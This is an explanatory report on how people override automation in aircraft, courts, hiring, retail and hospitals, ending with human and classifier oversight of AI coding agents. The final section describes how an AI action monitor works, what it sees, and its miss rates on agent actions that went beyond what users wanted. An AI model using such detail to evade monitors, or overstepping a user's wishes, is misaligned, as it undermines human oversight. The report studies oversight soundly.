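The captain pulled back on the sidestick immediately, but the ATSB found in its full report that the aircraft didn't respond for about two seconds, during which it dropped 150 feet. The pitch-down threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

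Better monitoring could not have prevented this, because the captain was already flying by hand, noticed at once and made the right correction. The autopilot was off, so he could not intervene by disconnecting it.

The crew then faced stall and overspeed warnings they could not silence and fault messages that kept reappearing. The aircraft was in alternate law, but they thought it was in direct law because the automatic trim had stopped working. They diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

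This was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. The ATSB thought a worse outcome was very unlikely. The ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records that Airbus redesigned the software so that false data from any one unit could not have the same effect. If hard limits prevent even a few crashes over that many hours, they are worth one accident like this.

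Checking one sensor against the others fails when two of them are wrong in the same way. In November 2014, two sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar angles over Spain. The computers used their readings and pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost thousands of feet. EASA then gave Airbus crews an emergency procedure to disable the protections by turning off two of the three air data units. Pilots can therefore override the protections, but only if they know or remember this indirect method.

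### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The Technical Advisory Board's *Report to Executive Director, FAA Aircraft Certification Service* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the system that adjusts trim at certain speeds and angles. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack got too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose.

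Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, after false sensor readings triggered MCAS. AviationPros' *FAA Finalizes its Plan for the Return of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2020) gives the combined death toll as 346.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, roughly half its nose-down range. Pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

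The Lion Air captain brought the nose back up more than 20 times, but MCAS pushed it down again each time. He then handed control to the first officer, who used the trim switches for shorter periods, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down. Boeing bypassed this feature for MCAS because pilots would often be pulling back when MCAS was meant to work. As a result, pulling back, the most natural response to a falling nose, did not stop MCAS from trimming the nose down.

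Pilots could still turn off the motor with two cutout switches. A different crew did so on the evening before the crash, when the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault. They had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and flew on to Jakarta. However, their maintenance entry did not mention the trim problem, and the crew manual did not describe MCAS, so the next crew had no reason to expect the problem.

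The cutout procedure also required physical strength. On the previous generation of 737s, one switch stopped only automatic trim, so pilots could still control the electric trim themselves. On the MAX, both switches turned off electric trim entirely, so pilots had to trim by hand, using a wheel beside their seats.

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but couldn't move the trim wheel. Their engines were still at takeoff power, and the air loads on the stabiliser increased as the aircraft sped up. Pulling the nose up with the elevator added to the load on the mechanism. The crew apparently turned electric trim back on to move the stabiliser with the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

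On both flights, the faulty sensor also set off false alerts. A stall warning shook the captain's control column for most of each flight, and the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had designed an alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The FAA had excused the MAX from parts of the newer alerting rule because Boeing had derived it from an older design.

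Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, during which the stabiliser would move about one degree. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. MCAS could complete a full activation in ten seconds. The NTSB found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to unwanted stabiliser movement without the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause.

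The FAA had limited information about MCAS while it was certifying the 737 Max. AIN's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order Boeing 737 Max* (2020) reports that Boeing presented MCAS as a change to an existing trim system that would operate only in limited conditions. The FAA therefore concentrated on parts it considered riskier, including the engines. Boeing did not send the FAA the formal safety assessments related to MCAS until more than four years into the five-year certification.

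### What changed on the MAX

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and kept it out of service for 20 months (Fehrm, 2020, *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*). The agency's review identified six design issues and one maintenance issue. Three of the design issues concern MCAS alone, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*.

| Before | After |
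|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | The software compares both, and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much |
| MCAS could act repeatedly on one false reading | It can act only once each time the angle becomes too high |
| Repeated activations could overpower the elevator | Pilots can always counter MCAS with the control column |
| The sensor disagreement alert worked only with an optional display | Every MAX has a working alert |
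| Manuals did not describe MCAS | Manuals describe it, and pilots train for the fault in a simulator |
| Some trim wires ran too close together | Boeing separated them |

Airlines also had to test each aircraft's sensors and make a check flight before carrying passengers again, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is right. Turning MCAS off when they disagree is sensible only if the aircraft is safe to fly without it, and EASA, the European regulator, concluded that it was. EASA also approved a procedure for stopping a false stall warning by pulling its circuit breaker. This removes a serious distraction, but the breaker is much less convenient than a switch designed for the purpose.

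### When the aircraft takes control from the pilot

Some automation is designed to take over from the pilot. In 2014, the US Air Force began installing an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in its F-16s. The system stores a map of the terrain and continually predicts the jet's path. If the jet is about to run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness and flew home. By the early 2020s the system's developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

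This record is much better evidence than the count of malfunctions that pilots managed, even though it comes from people with an interest in the system. A jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed if the system hadn't intervened. The total doesn't give a success rate, since it leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent.

Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would turn off a collision-avoidance system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made doing no harm the first priority, staying out of the pilot's way the second, and preventing collisions the third. The system waits until almost the last moment to act, by which time a pilot who intended to pull up would nearly always have done so. Waiting reduces false alarms, but it leaves little margin if the map or the prediction is wrong.

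The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre by holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. Only a conscious pilot can do this, so the system can start the manoeuvre without first checking whether the pilot is conscious.

Garmin's emergency autoland system for small aircraft starts when a passenger presses a button or when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It selects an airport, flies there, radios controllers in a synthetic voice, lands and stops the engines. A pilot can cancel it by pressing the ordinary autopilot disconnect button.

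Garmin Autoland's first reported emergency use came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and landed itself near Denver. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with controllers. The operator said the system started by itself when cabin pressure fell too low, according to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*.

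heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. They were conscious and could have overridden it. The event therefore shows that the system can complete a real emergency landing, but not that the pilots would have crashed without it.

Leaving the system on was a reasonable choice. The pilots were over mountains, in cloud and icing, and didn't know why they had lost cabin pressure. According to the operator, they could only leave everything to the system or take everything back. The system's synthetic voice also wrongly told controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. Controllers who believe that will clear the way for the aircraft but won't expect anyone aboard to change the plan.

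### What an override needs

A pilot should be able to override automation with one obvious action, ideally the first one a frightened person would try. Pilots pushed the column at Nagoya and pulled it on the MAX, but neither action stopped the stabiliser. Designers can find out what pilots try first by simulating the fault without warning them, and then make that action work.

Once pilots take control, they should keep it until they choose to give it back. On the MAX they could lose it five seconds after releasing a switch. When an Air France 747 was landing in Tahiti in 1993, the automation began a go-around. The pilot held the thrust levers back by hand but didn't disconnect the automation. One lever slipped from his grip and its engine went to full power. The aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon, causing four minor injuries.

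Pilots need to see both whether the automation is on and what it is doing to the aircraft. The Nagoya crew could see their modes but did not know that the stabiliser had reached its limit. More information does not always help, however. The Qantas crew had dozens of messages and still picked the wrong control law.

A designer who relies on pilots to correct a fault has to give slow pilots, as well as average ones, enough time to respond. That time should be measured in tests that include every alert the fault would cause. On Qantas Flight 72, the pilots could not realistically have responded in time, because people hit the ceiling within two seconds. When a fault causes harm that quickly, the software has to reject the false data itself.

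The aircraft should be in a safe condition when the pilot takes over. At Nagoya, the autopilot left the stabiliser at its limit, so the crew could barely control the aircraft after disconnecting the autopilot. Designers can reduce this risk by stopping automatic trim when a pilot resists it, or by warning the pilot of bad trim before the autopilot disconnects.

Designers can also reduce how often pilots must take over. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected when it lost reliable airspeed data. According to Airbus' *Safety beyond standard* (2023), the A350 was the company's first aircraft with an autopilot that could compensate for such failures and stay in control. Airbus has been adding this capability to the A320 and A330 since 2020. Pilots of these aircraft should face fewer sudden takeovers, but the remaining ones will probably involve worse failures.

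These requirements can conflict. A capable pilot should keep authority over the aircraft throughout, but an unconscious pilot could die if the system waited for permission to act. The F-16 system therefore acts without permission and lets the pilot cancel. A pilot could also use the cancel switch to crash on purpose. Removing the switch would prevent that, but it would leave the pilot unable to overrule the system when its map or a sensor reading is wrong.

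## Do human overrides improve decisions in courts, hospitals and businesses?

A judge's decision to detain a defendant against a computer's advice is harder to evaluate than a pilot's decision to disconnect a misbehaving autopilot. The pilot usually finds out within seconds whether that helped, but the judge never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. Still, people in courts, hospitals and businesses reject automated advice thousands of times a year, and they usually leave a record of both the advice and the decision. Researchers can therefore count these overrides, which nobody has managed to do for airline flying.

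### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose a risk-scoring program recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and a judge detains ten of them anyway. Of the 90 she releases, nine miss court or commit another offence. Nobody can tell from the court's records whether all ten detained defendants would have done the same, so that her overrides prevented ten cases of misconduct, or whether none would have, so that she jailed ten people needlessly.

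Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) faced this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in a large US city. When they assumed first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved, and then that all of them would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

The researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They could do this because defendants arrested at the same time and place got a judge more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a given cutoff, so the misconduct rate among those they released was close to the rate for everyone below that cutoff. The researchers fitted a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to the point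 where a judge would release everyone below the cutoff, then repeated this at many cutoffs. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge wouldn't look like a poor predictor.

A business can run an experiment instead, by blocking some of its managers' overrides and comparing the profits. When a software fault has given staff the wrong advice, researchers can also work out later what the advice should have been and check whether staff were already rejecting the wrong version. For sales forecasts, researchers can simply compare both the computer's forecast and the planner's revision with what customers bought.

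### Bail judges

The bail study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges rejected 18 percent of the algorithm's recommendations overall. They rejected 12 percent of those to release a defendant and 54 percent of those to detain one. By law, judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss court or commit a new offence, which gives researchers an unusually clear measure of success.

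The misconduct rate among defendants whom judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69 percent did worse than they would have by choosing at random. The margin of error on the 69 percent figure is about 28 percentage points either way.

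Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released misbehaved. The researchers estimate that if judges had released everyone, the rate would have been 14.7 percent. Taken at face value, this means that about 9 percent of the detained defendants would have misbehaved, a lower rate than among those released. But the 14.7 percent estimate could be off by about two points, which is enough to make the two groups equally risky. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate among released people but raised total misconduct from about 13 cases per 100 defendants to about 15.

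About 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants with similar scores. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, though these factors did predict misconduct. After a case in which an unrelated defendant had allegedly committed a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

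This looks like skill rather than luck, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half. But the judges had little chance to learn anything useful about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and the judge usually asked no questions. Judges who questioned defendants properly might do better, or they might have more irrelevant details to react to.

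Override rates also depend on who gets the blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because following official advice protects judges from criticism. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. A falling override rate may therefore mean only that judges have become more worried about blame.

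### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Employers rarely learn how the applicants they turned down would have performed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examines 15 firms that were filling the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to call-centre work or data entry. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Workers hired after a location introduced the test stayed about 25 percent longer. Longer stays are valuable because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training.

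The 445 managers could still hire whomever they liked. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. The 18 percent for bail is a share of recommendations, so the two figures aren't comparable.

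Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed 6 to 7 percent less time, even in comparisons between managers at the same location with similar applicants.

Managers chose how many exceptions to make, so other differences between them could explain the result. The data also leave out job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one declined would appear to have overridden the test. The result held when the researchers kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely.

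They also looked at applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed 4 percent longer than the yellow applicants hired first, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with red applicants hired first, passed-over green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer and passed-over yellow applicants about 12 percent longer. Managers also don't seem to have been giving up long service for better work. Among the quarter of workers whose hourly output the firms recorded, output was no higher where managers made more exceptions.

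The study doesn't identify a type of exception that helped. Hoffman and colleagues point out that interviews may reveal more in jobs that need greater skill or teamwork.

### Stock, prices and sales forecasts

Retailers can test overrides more directly. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020), by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, reports an experiment at a car parts chain where merchants could overrule the software that made stocking decisions. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent. The merchants made better decisions than the software about products with growing sales, but worse ones about mature and declining products. One likely reason is that a growing product has a short sales history, which gives the software little data to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need the part.

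*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025) reports the opposite result from a later experiment at a spare parts chain. Letting merchants change the demand forecast that went into the stocking algorithm raised profitability by 4.92 percent on average. A merchant who changes the forecast only has to predict demand, because the software still works out how much stock to order, while one who overrides the order has to do both. This difference may not explain the whole gap between the results, since the experiments may have differed in other ways.

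*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can replace it with a larger one. Their overrides covered about 7 percent of daily prices but 15 percent of revenue. The managers follow fashion closely and may spot a trend before it shows in the sales data. But they set the same discount in every country, whereas the algorithm can vary it by country.

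In the first experiment, which covered 32,000 products, Zalando blocked a selection of human prices that its software predicted would do badly, and profits rose. In the second, which covered 650,000 products, it blocked human prices regardless of the prediction. Revenue fell and profits did not change significantly, although the overrides that the software predicted would do well did increase profits. Zalando could therefore allow the better overrides and block the worse ones, as long as the predictions remained accurate.

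Robert Fildes and colleagues published the best-known study of sales forecasts in 2009. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies, where planners could revise the computer's forecasts. Planners at three of the companies revised most of the forecasts and on average made them more accurate, but the changes at the fourth, a retailer, made forecasts worse.

Large revisions to forecasts tended to help, while small ones often made them worse. Reductions helped much more often than increases, which were also more often in the wrong direction. A planner who cuts a forecast by 40 percent probably knows something specific, such as that a customer has cancelled an order, while one who raises it by 3 percent may just be tinkering or being too optimistic.

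All these averages come from systems that were working more or less normally, so they leave out much of the value of having someone to stop a disaster. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca's *Believing in Analytics* mentions automated pricing that put a textbook on sale for $23 million. Another failure priced thousands of products at a penny, and some small sellers lost up to £100,000. A person needs no expertise to see that these prices are wrong. A company could lose money on its managers' everyday overrides and still want someone with the power to stop such a mistake.

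### The child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that people can spot a failing algorithm comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. A program searches public records and gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor agrees to override them.

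For a time, a technical fault made the program miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out what the scores should have been. In 2020 they reported that staff were more likely to reject a score when it was wrong, even when rejecting it required a supervisor's approval.

Besides seeing the score, staff heard what the caller alleged and could look up many of the family's records. They had good reason to doubt a low score if the family had a long history of serious reports.

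The study shows that the staff's overrides contained information about the program's errors, unlike most of the bail judges' overrides. It doesn't prove that the overrides made children safer. Even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, and staff who rejected a faulty score may sometimes have made the wrong decision for the family.

The two results can both be true. The bail study measured overrides when the algorithm was working as designed, while De-Arteaga's team compared faulty scores with sound ones. If faults are rare, people may catch many of them and still make decisions worse on average by also rejecting a lot of good advice.

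Overrides can affect racial disparities as well as accuracy. In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found that if Allegheny County had followed the scores alone, the shares of Black and white children whose cases it investigated would have differed by 20 percentage points. Staff decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on how much the underlying risks differ and how much the records exaggerate the difference.

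### When nine alerts in ten get overridden

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses. In a 2020 review of 23 studies, Tahmina Nasrin Poly and colleagues found average override rates between 46 and 96 percent. Such high rates aren't necessarily a serious safety problem, because when reviewers checked the overrides against patients' records, they judged between 29 and 100 percent of them appropriate.

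Suppose two hospitals have equally careful doctors, and ten in every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous. Both hospitals' software flags all ten, but the first issues 20 alerts in total and the second issues 200. Doctors at both hospitals change nine of the ten dangerous prescriptions and override every other alert. The first hospital's override rate is 55 percent and the second's is 95.5 percent, although one dangerous prescription gets through at each. The second hospital's rate is higher only because its software issues more false alarms. In practice, its doctors would probably also miss more dangerous prescriptions, because they would get used to dismissing alerts.

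Karen Nanji and colleagues examined more than 157,000 alerts to doctors treating outpatients, in a study published in 2014. Doctors overrode 53 percent of them, and reviewers judged about 53 percent of the overrides appropriate. Reviewers approved of 92 percent of the overrides of allergy alerts but only 12 percent of those of advice about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode more than three-quarters of each kind, so a hospital that set a single target for its override rate would miss this difference. It should fix or remove many of the allergy alerts and find out why doctors ignore the ones about kidneys.

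Reviewers' judgements of overrides seem to be related to patients' outcomes. In a 2018 intensive care study, Adrian Wong and colleagues found about 16 actual or potential injuries from drugs per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with fewer than three per 100 appropriate ones. Patients whose doctors override alerts inappropriately may also be sicker or harder to treat, which could explain some of the difference.

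### Are people with AI better than either alone?

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. People working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Whether overrides helped depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time and the AI 73 percent. Together they were right 69 percent of the time, so people were overriding good advice more often than bad. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people scored 81 percent and the AI 73 percent, but together they reached 90 percent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at telling when the AI is wrong.

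Combining humans and AI reduced performance on decision tasks. Combinations did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the results came from these tasks, and their average gain could have been due to chance.

All of the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they are weak evidence about recent AI systems. Newer trials mostly find that AI helps people, but few show that people improve on what the AI does alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues published a trial in 2025 in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In an earlier trial by the same group, on diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had scored well below the model alone. The tasks were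 different, so doctors had not necessarily become better at using it.

Members of the public can do worse with a language model than the model does alone. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems. Language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people using any other sources they chose. They often left out details the model needed, and sometimes ignored a correct suggestion.

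Larger trials in real clinics are more encouraging. A Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women tested breast screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read each image. Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists. Follow-up results in 2026 showed 12 percent fewer cancers appearing between screenings, although that difference could be due to chance. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, and no group was screened by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists' overrides helped.

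An online fact-checking experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky (2025) tested ways to divide work between people and an AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide alone when it was confident and sent the uncertain cases to people. Almost all the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the AI's prediction in the uncertain ones added very little. This arrangement may suit a fact-checking service, but it relies on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong, and the faulty program in Allegheny County gave no sign of uncertainty.

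### What separates the helpful overrides?

| Decision | Overrides that helped | Overrides that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Bail (Angelova and colleagues) | Those of about one judge in ten | Those of most other judges |
| Hiring (Hoffman and colleagues) | No type identified | Frequent exceptions, especially for red applicants |
| Stocking (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Growing products | Mature and declining products |
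| Fashion prices (Huelden and colleagues) | Those that software predicted would do well | Those that it predicted would do badly |
| Sales forecasts (Fildes and colleagues) | Large changes and reductions | Small changes, and many increases |
| Child-welfare scores (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Rejections of faulty scores, though effects on children are unknown | Not measured |
| Medication alerts (Nanji and colleagues) | Most overrides of allergy alerts | Most overrides of kidney advice |

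The first two columns fit the broken-leg case described earlier, in which a person should overrule a formula because they know something the formula leaves out. Merchants had such knowledge about growing products, and hotline staff had it when they heard the call. Amin and colleagues show why separate evidence can be valuable. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor should treat it only if it is more likely than not. The doctor's examination multiplies the odds by 40, and so does an AI's independent reading of the blood tests. Either one alone raises the probability to only about 4 percent, too low to treat. Together they raise it to about 62 percent.

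But private information helps only if people know which facts matter, and interviews and case files contain many that don't. The hiring managers had interviews and résumés that the test did not use, and their exceptions still went badly. The weaker judges had the same written reports as the better ones.

The size of an override is a less reliable guide to whether it helps than the forecasting study suggests. Hiring a red applicant over a green one departs further from the test than hiring a yellow one, and it turned out worse. At Zalando, the most harmful overrides were those the software predicted would lose the most profit compared with its own price. Large changes probably helped the forecasters because they usually had a specific reason for making them. If a company told planners to make only large changes, they might make larger changes without having better reasons for them.

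Prompt feedback ought to help people learn when to override, but the evidence is mixed. Recruiters in the hiring study had little chance to learn from their mistakes because they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Bail judges also had little chance, because they worked in rotation and a defendant who offended again usually came before a different judge. However, the merchants selling car parts could see their sales and still lost money. In the forecasting study, the retailer's planners revised their forecasts weekly and did worse than planners at the other companies, who revised theirs monthly.

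Feedback may need to be about the override itself. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 15 clinics in Nairobi where software built on an OpenAI model gave clinicians a red alert if it detected a serious problem with a patient's care. At first, clinicians left the problem unresolved in at least 35 percent of visits. This fell to about 20 percent after managers began coaching them and showing them their own figures. Doctors who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors than those without it, but patients did not report significantly better recoveries. OpenAI helped to run the study. The study measured how often clinicians complied with alerts, so it doesn't show whether they learned to recognise incorrect alerts.

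To test feedback properly, an organisation would have to tell some people, chosen at random, how their overrides had turned out, which requires knowing what would have happened without them. Zalando can find this out by randomly blocking some of its managers' discounts, at the risk of losing a few sales, but a child-welfare hotline would have to ignore some of its staff when they said that a child was in danger.

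## How is human override designed for AI agents, and does it work?

Override is much easier to test on AI agents than on a child-welfare hotline, because a software company can ask a programmer to approve a dangerous command and record the answer without ever running it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or messaging other agents. Anthropic develops the Claude language models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a fault in a website, it reads the files, edits them, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Most of the data on how people supervise agents come from programming.

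### Approve each action, or watch and interrupt

Claude Code's original default was to show the user each command or file change and wait for a yes or no. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale described earlier, where the system acts only if the person agrees. The user can also let the agent run and interrupt it if something looks wrong, which is closer to level 7. An agent can delete a folder faster than anyone can read the command, so interrupting it protects the user only when the action is slow or reversible.

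Requiring approval seems safer only if users read the prompts. In March 2026, users accepted 93 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The override rate therefore fell from 7 percent of prompts to 3 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 percent. The users, the models and the commands all changed as the rate rose from 93 percent, so the rise doesn't show that people became more careless. Users can also write rules that exempt commands from the prompts. By June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written one, and most of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions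 started with the prompts turned off.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That is plausible, since a plan is in ordinary language and arrives once, before the work starts. But people mostly reject a plan because they want something done differently, which may happen far more often than they encounter a dangerous command. To compare their attention fairly, researchers would have to put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a command prompt.

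### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share is over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupt more often, stopping the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

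These trends are compatible because users who check every command can reject it before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt. If they turn off the approval prompts, they can object only by interrupting.

A change in the mix of users could produce the whole pattern without anyone changing their habits. Suppose people who approve each action interrupt 1 percent of turns, and people who let the agent run interrupt 21 percent. If 20 percent of sessions run automatically, the average is 5 percent, and if 40 percent do, it is 9 percent. But this requires a 21-fold difference in interruption rates between the two styles, so something else is probably contributing. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may be monitoring actively and know better when to step in, or may be attempting harder tasks that need more human input.

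Not every interruption is an override. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 percent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users let about 91 percent of turns run without interruption, and the data can't show how many of those they should have stopped.

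Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does this more often than people interrupt it. These pauses can help catch mistakes the agent is unsure about, but not ones it makes confidently. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare human approval with an automated classifier, a second AI model that decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

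The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other cells in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

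Using both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it caught.

The testers had less reason to be careful than an engineer looking after a company's database. None of their own files were at risk, and anyone who guessed that the environment was a sandbox could reasonably click through the prompts. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent figure is good evidence about people clicking through routine prompts on someone else's project, but much weaker evidence about an expert making one important decision.

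Early in a session, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5 percent, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This resembles the complacency experiments described earlier, though part of the drop may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts. Even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main problem. Showing people fewer prompts might triple their refusal rate and still let most dangerous commands through.

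Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent. The company commissioned the study, sells the product and announced in the same article that "auto mode", which uses the classifier, would become the default for new sessions on most plans from 14 August 2026. In October it said it would extend the change to most Claude apps. None of this makes the result wrong. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is so large that better testers would probably narrow it without closing it.

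### What the classifier gets wrong

In auto mode, a classifier checks every action except harmless ones, such as reading files, and edits inside the user's project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. The March account reports that the classifier raises some false alarms.

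| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Misses in 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5 percent | 6.6 percent |
| Both stages | 0.4 percent | 17 percent |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it makes the classifier miss more actions it should flag. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for this kind of action could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

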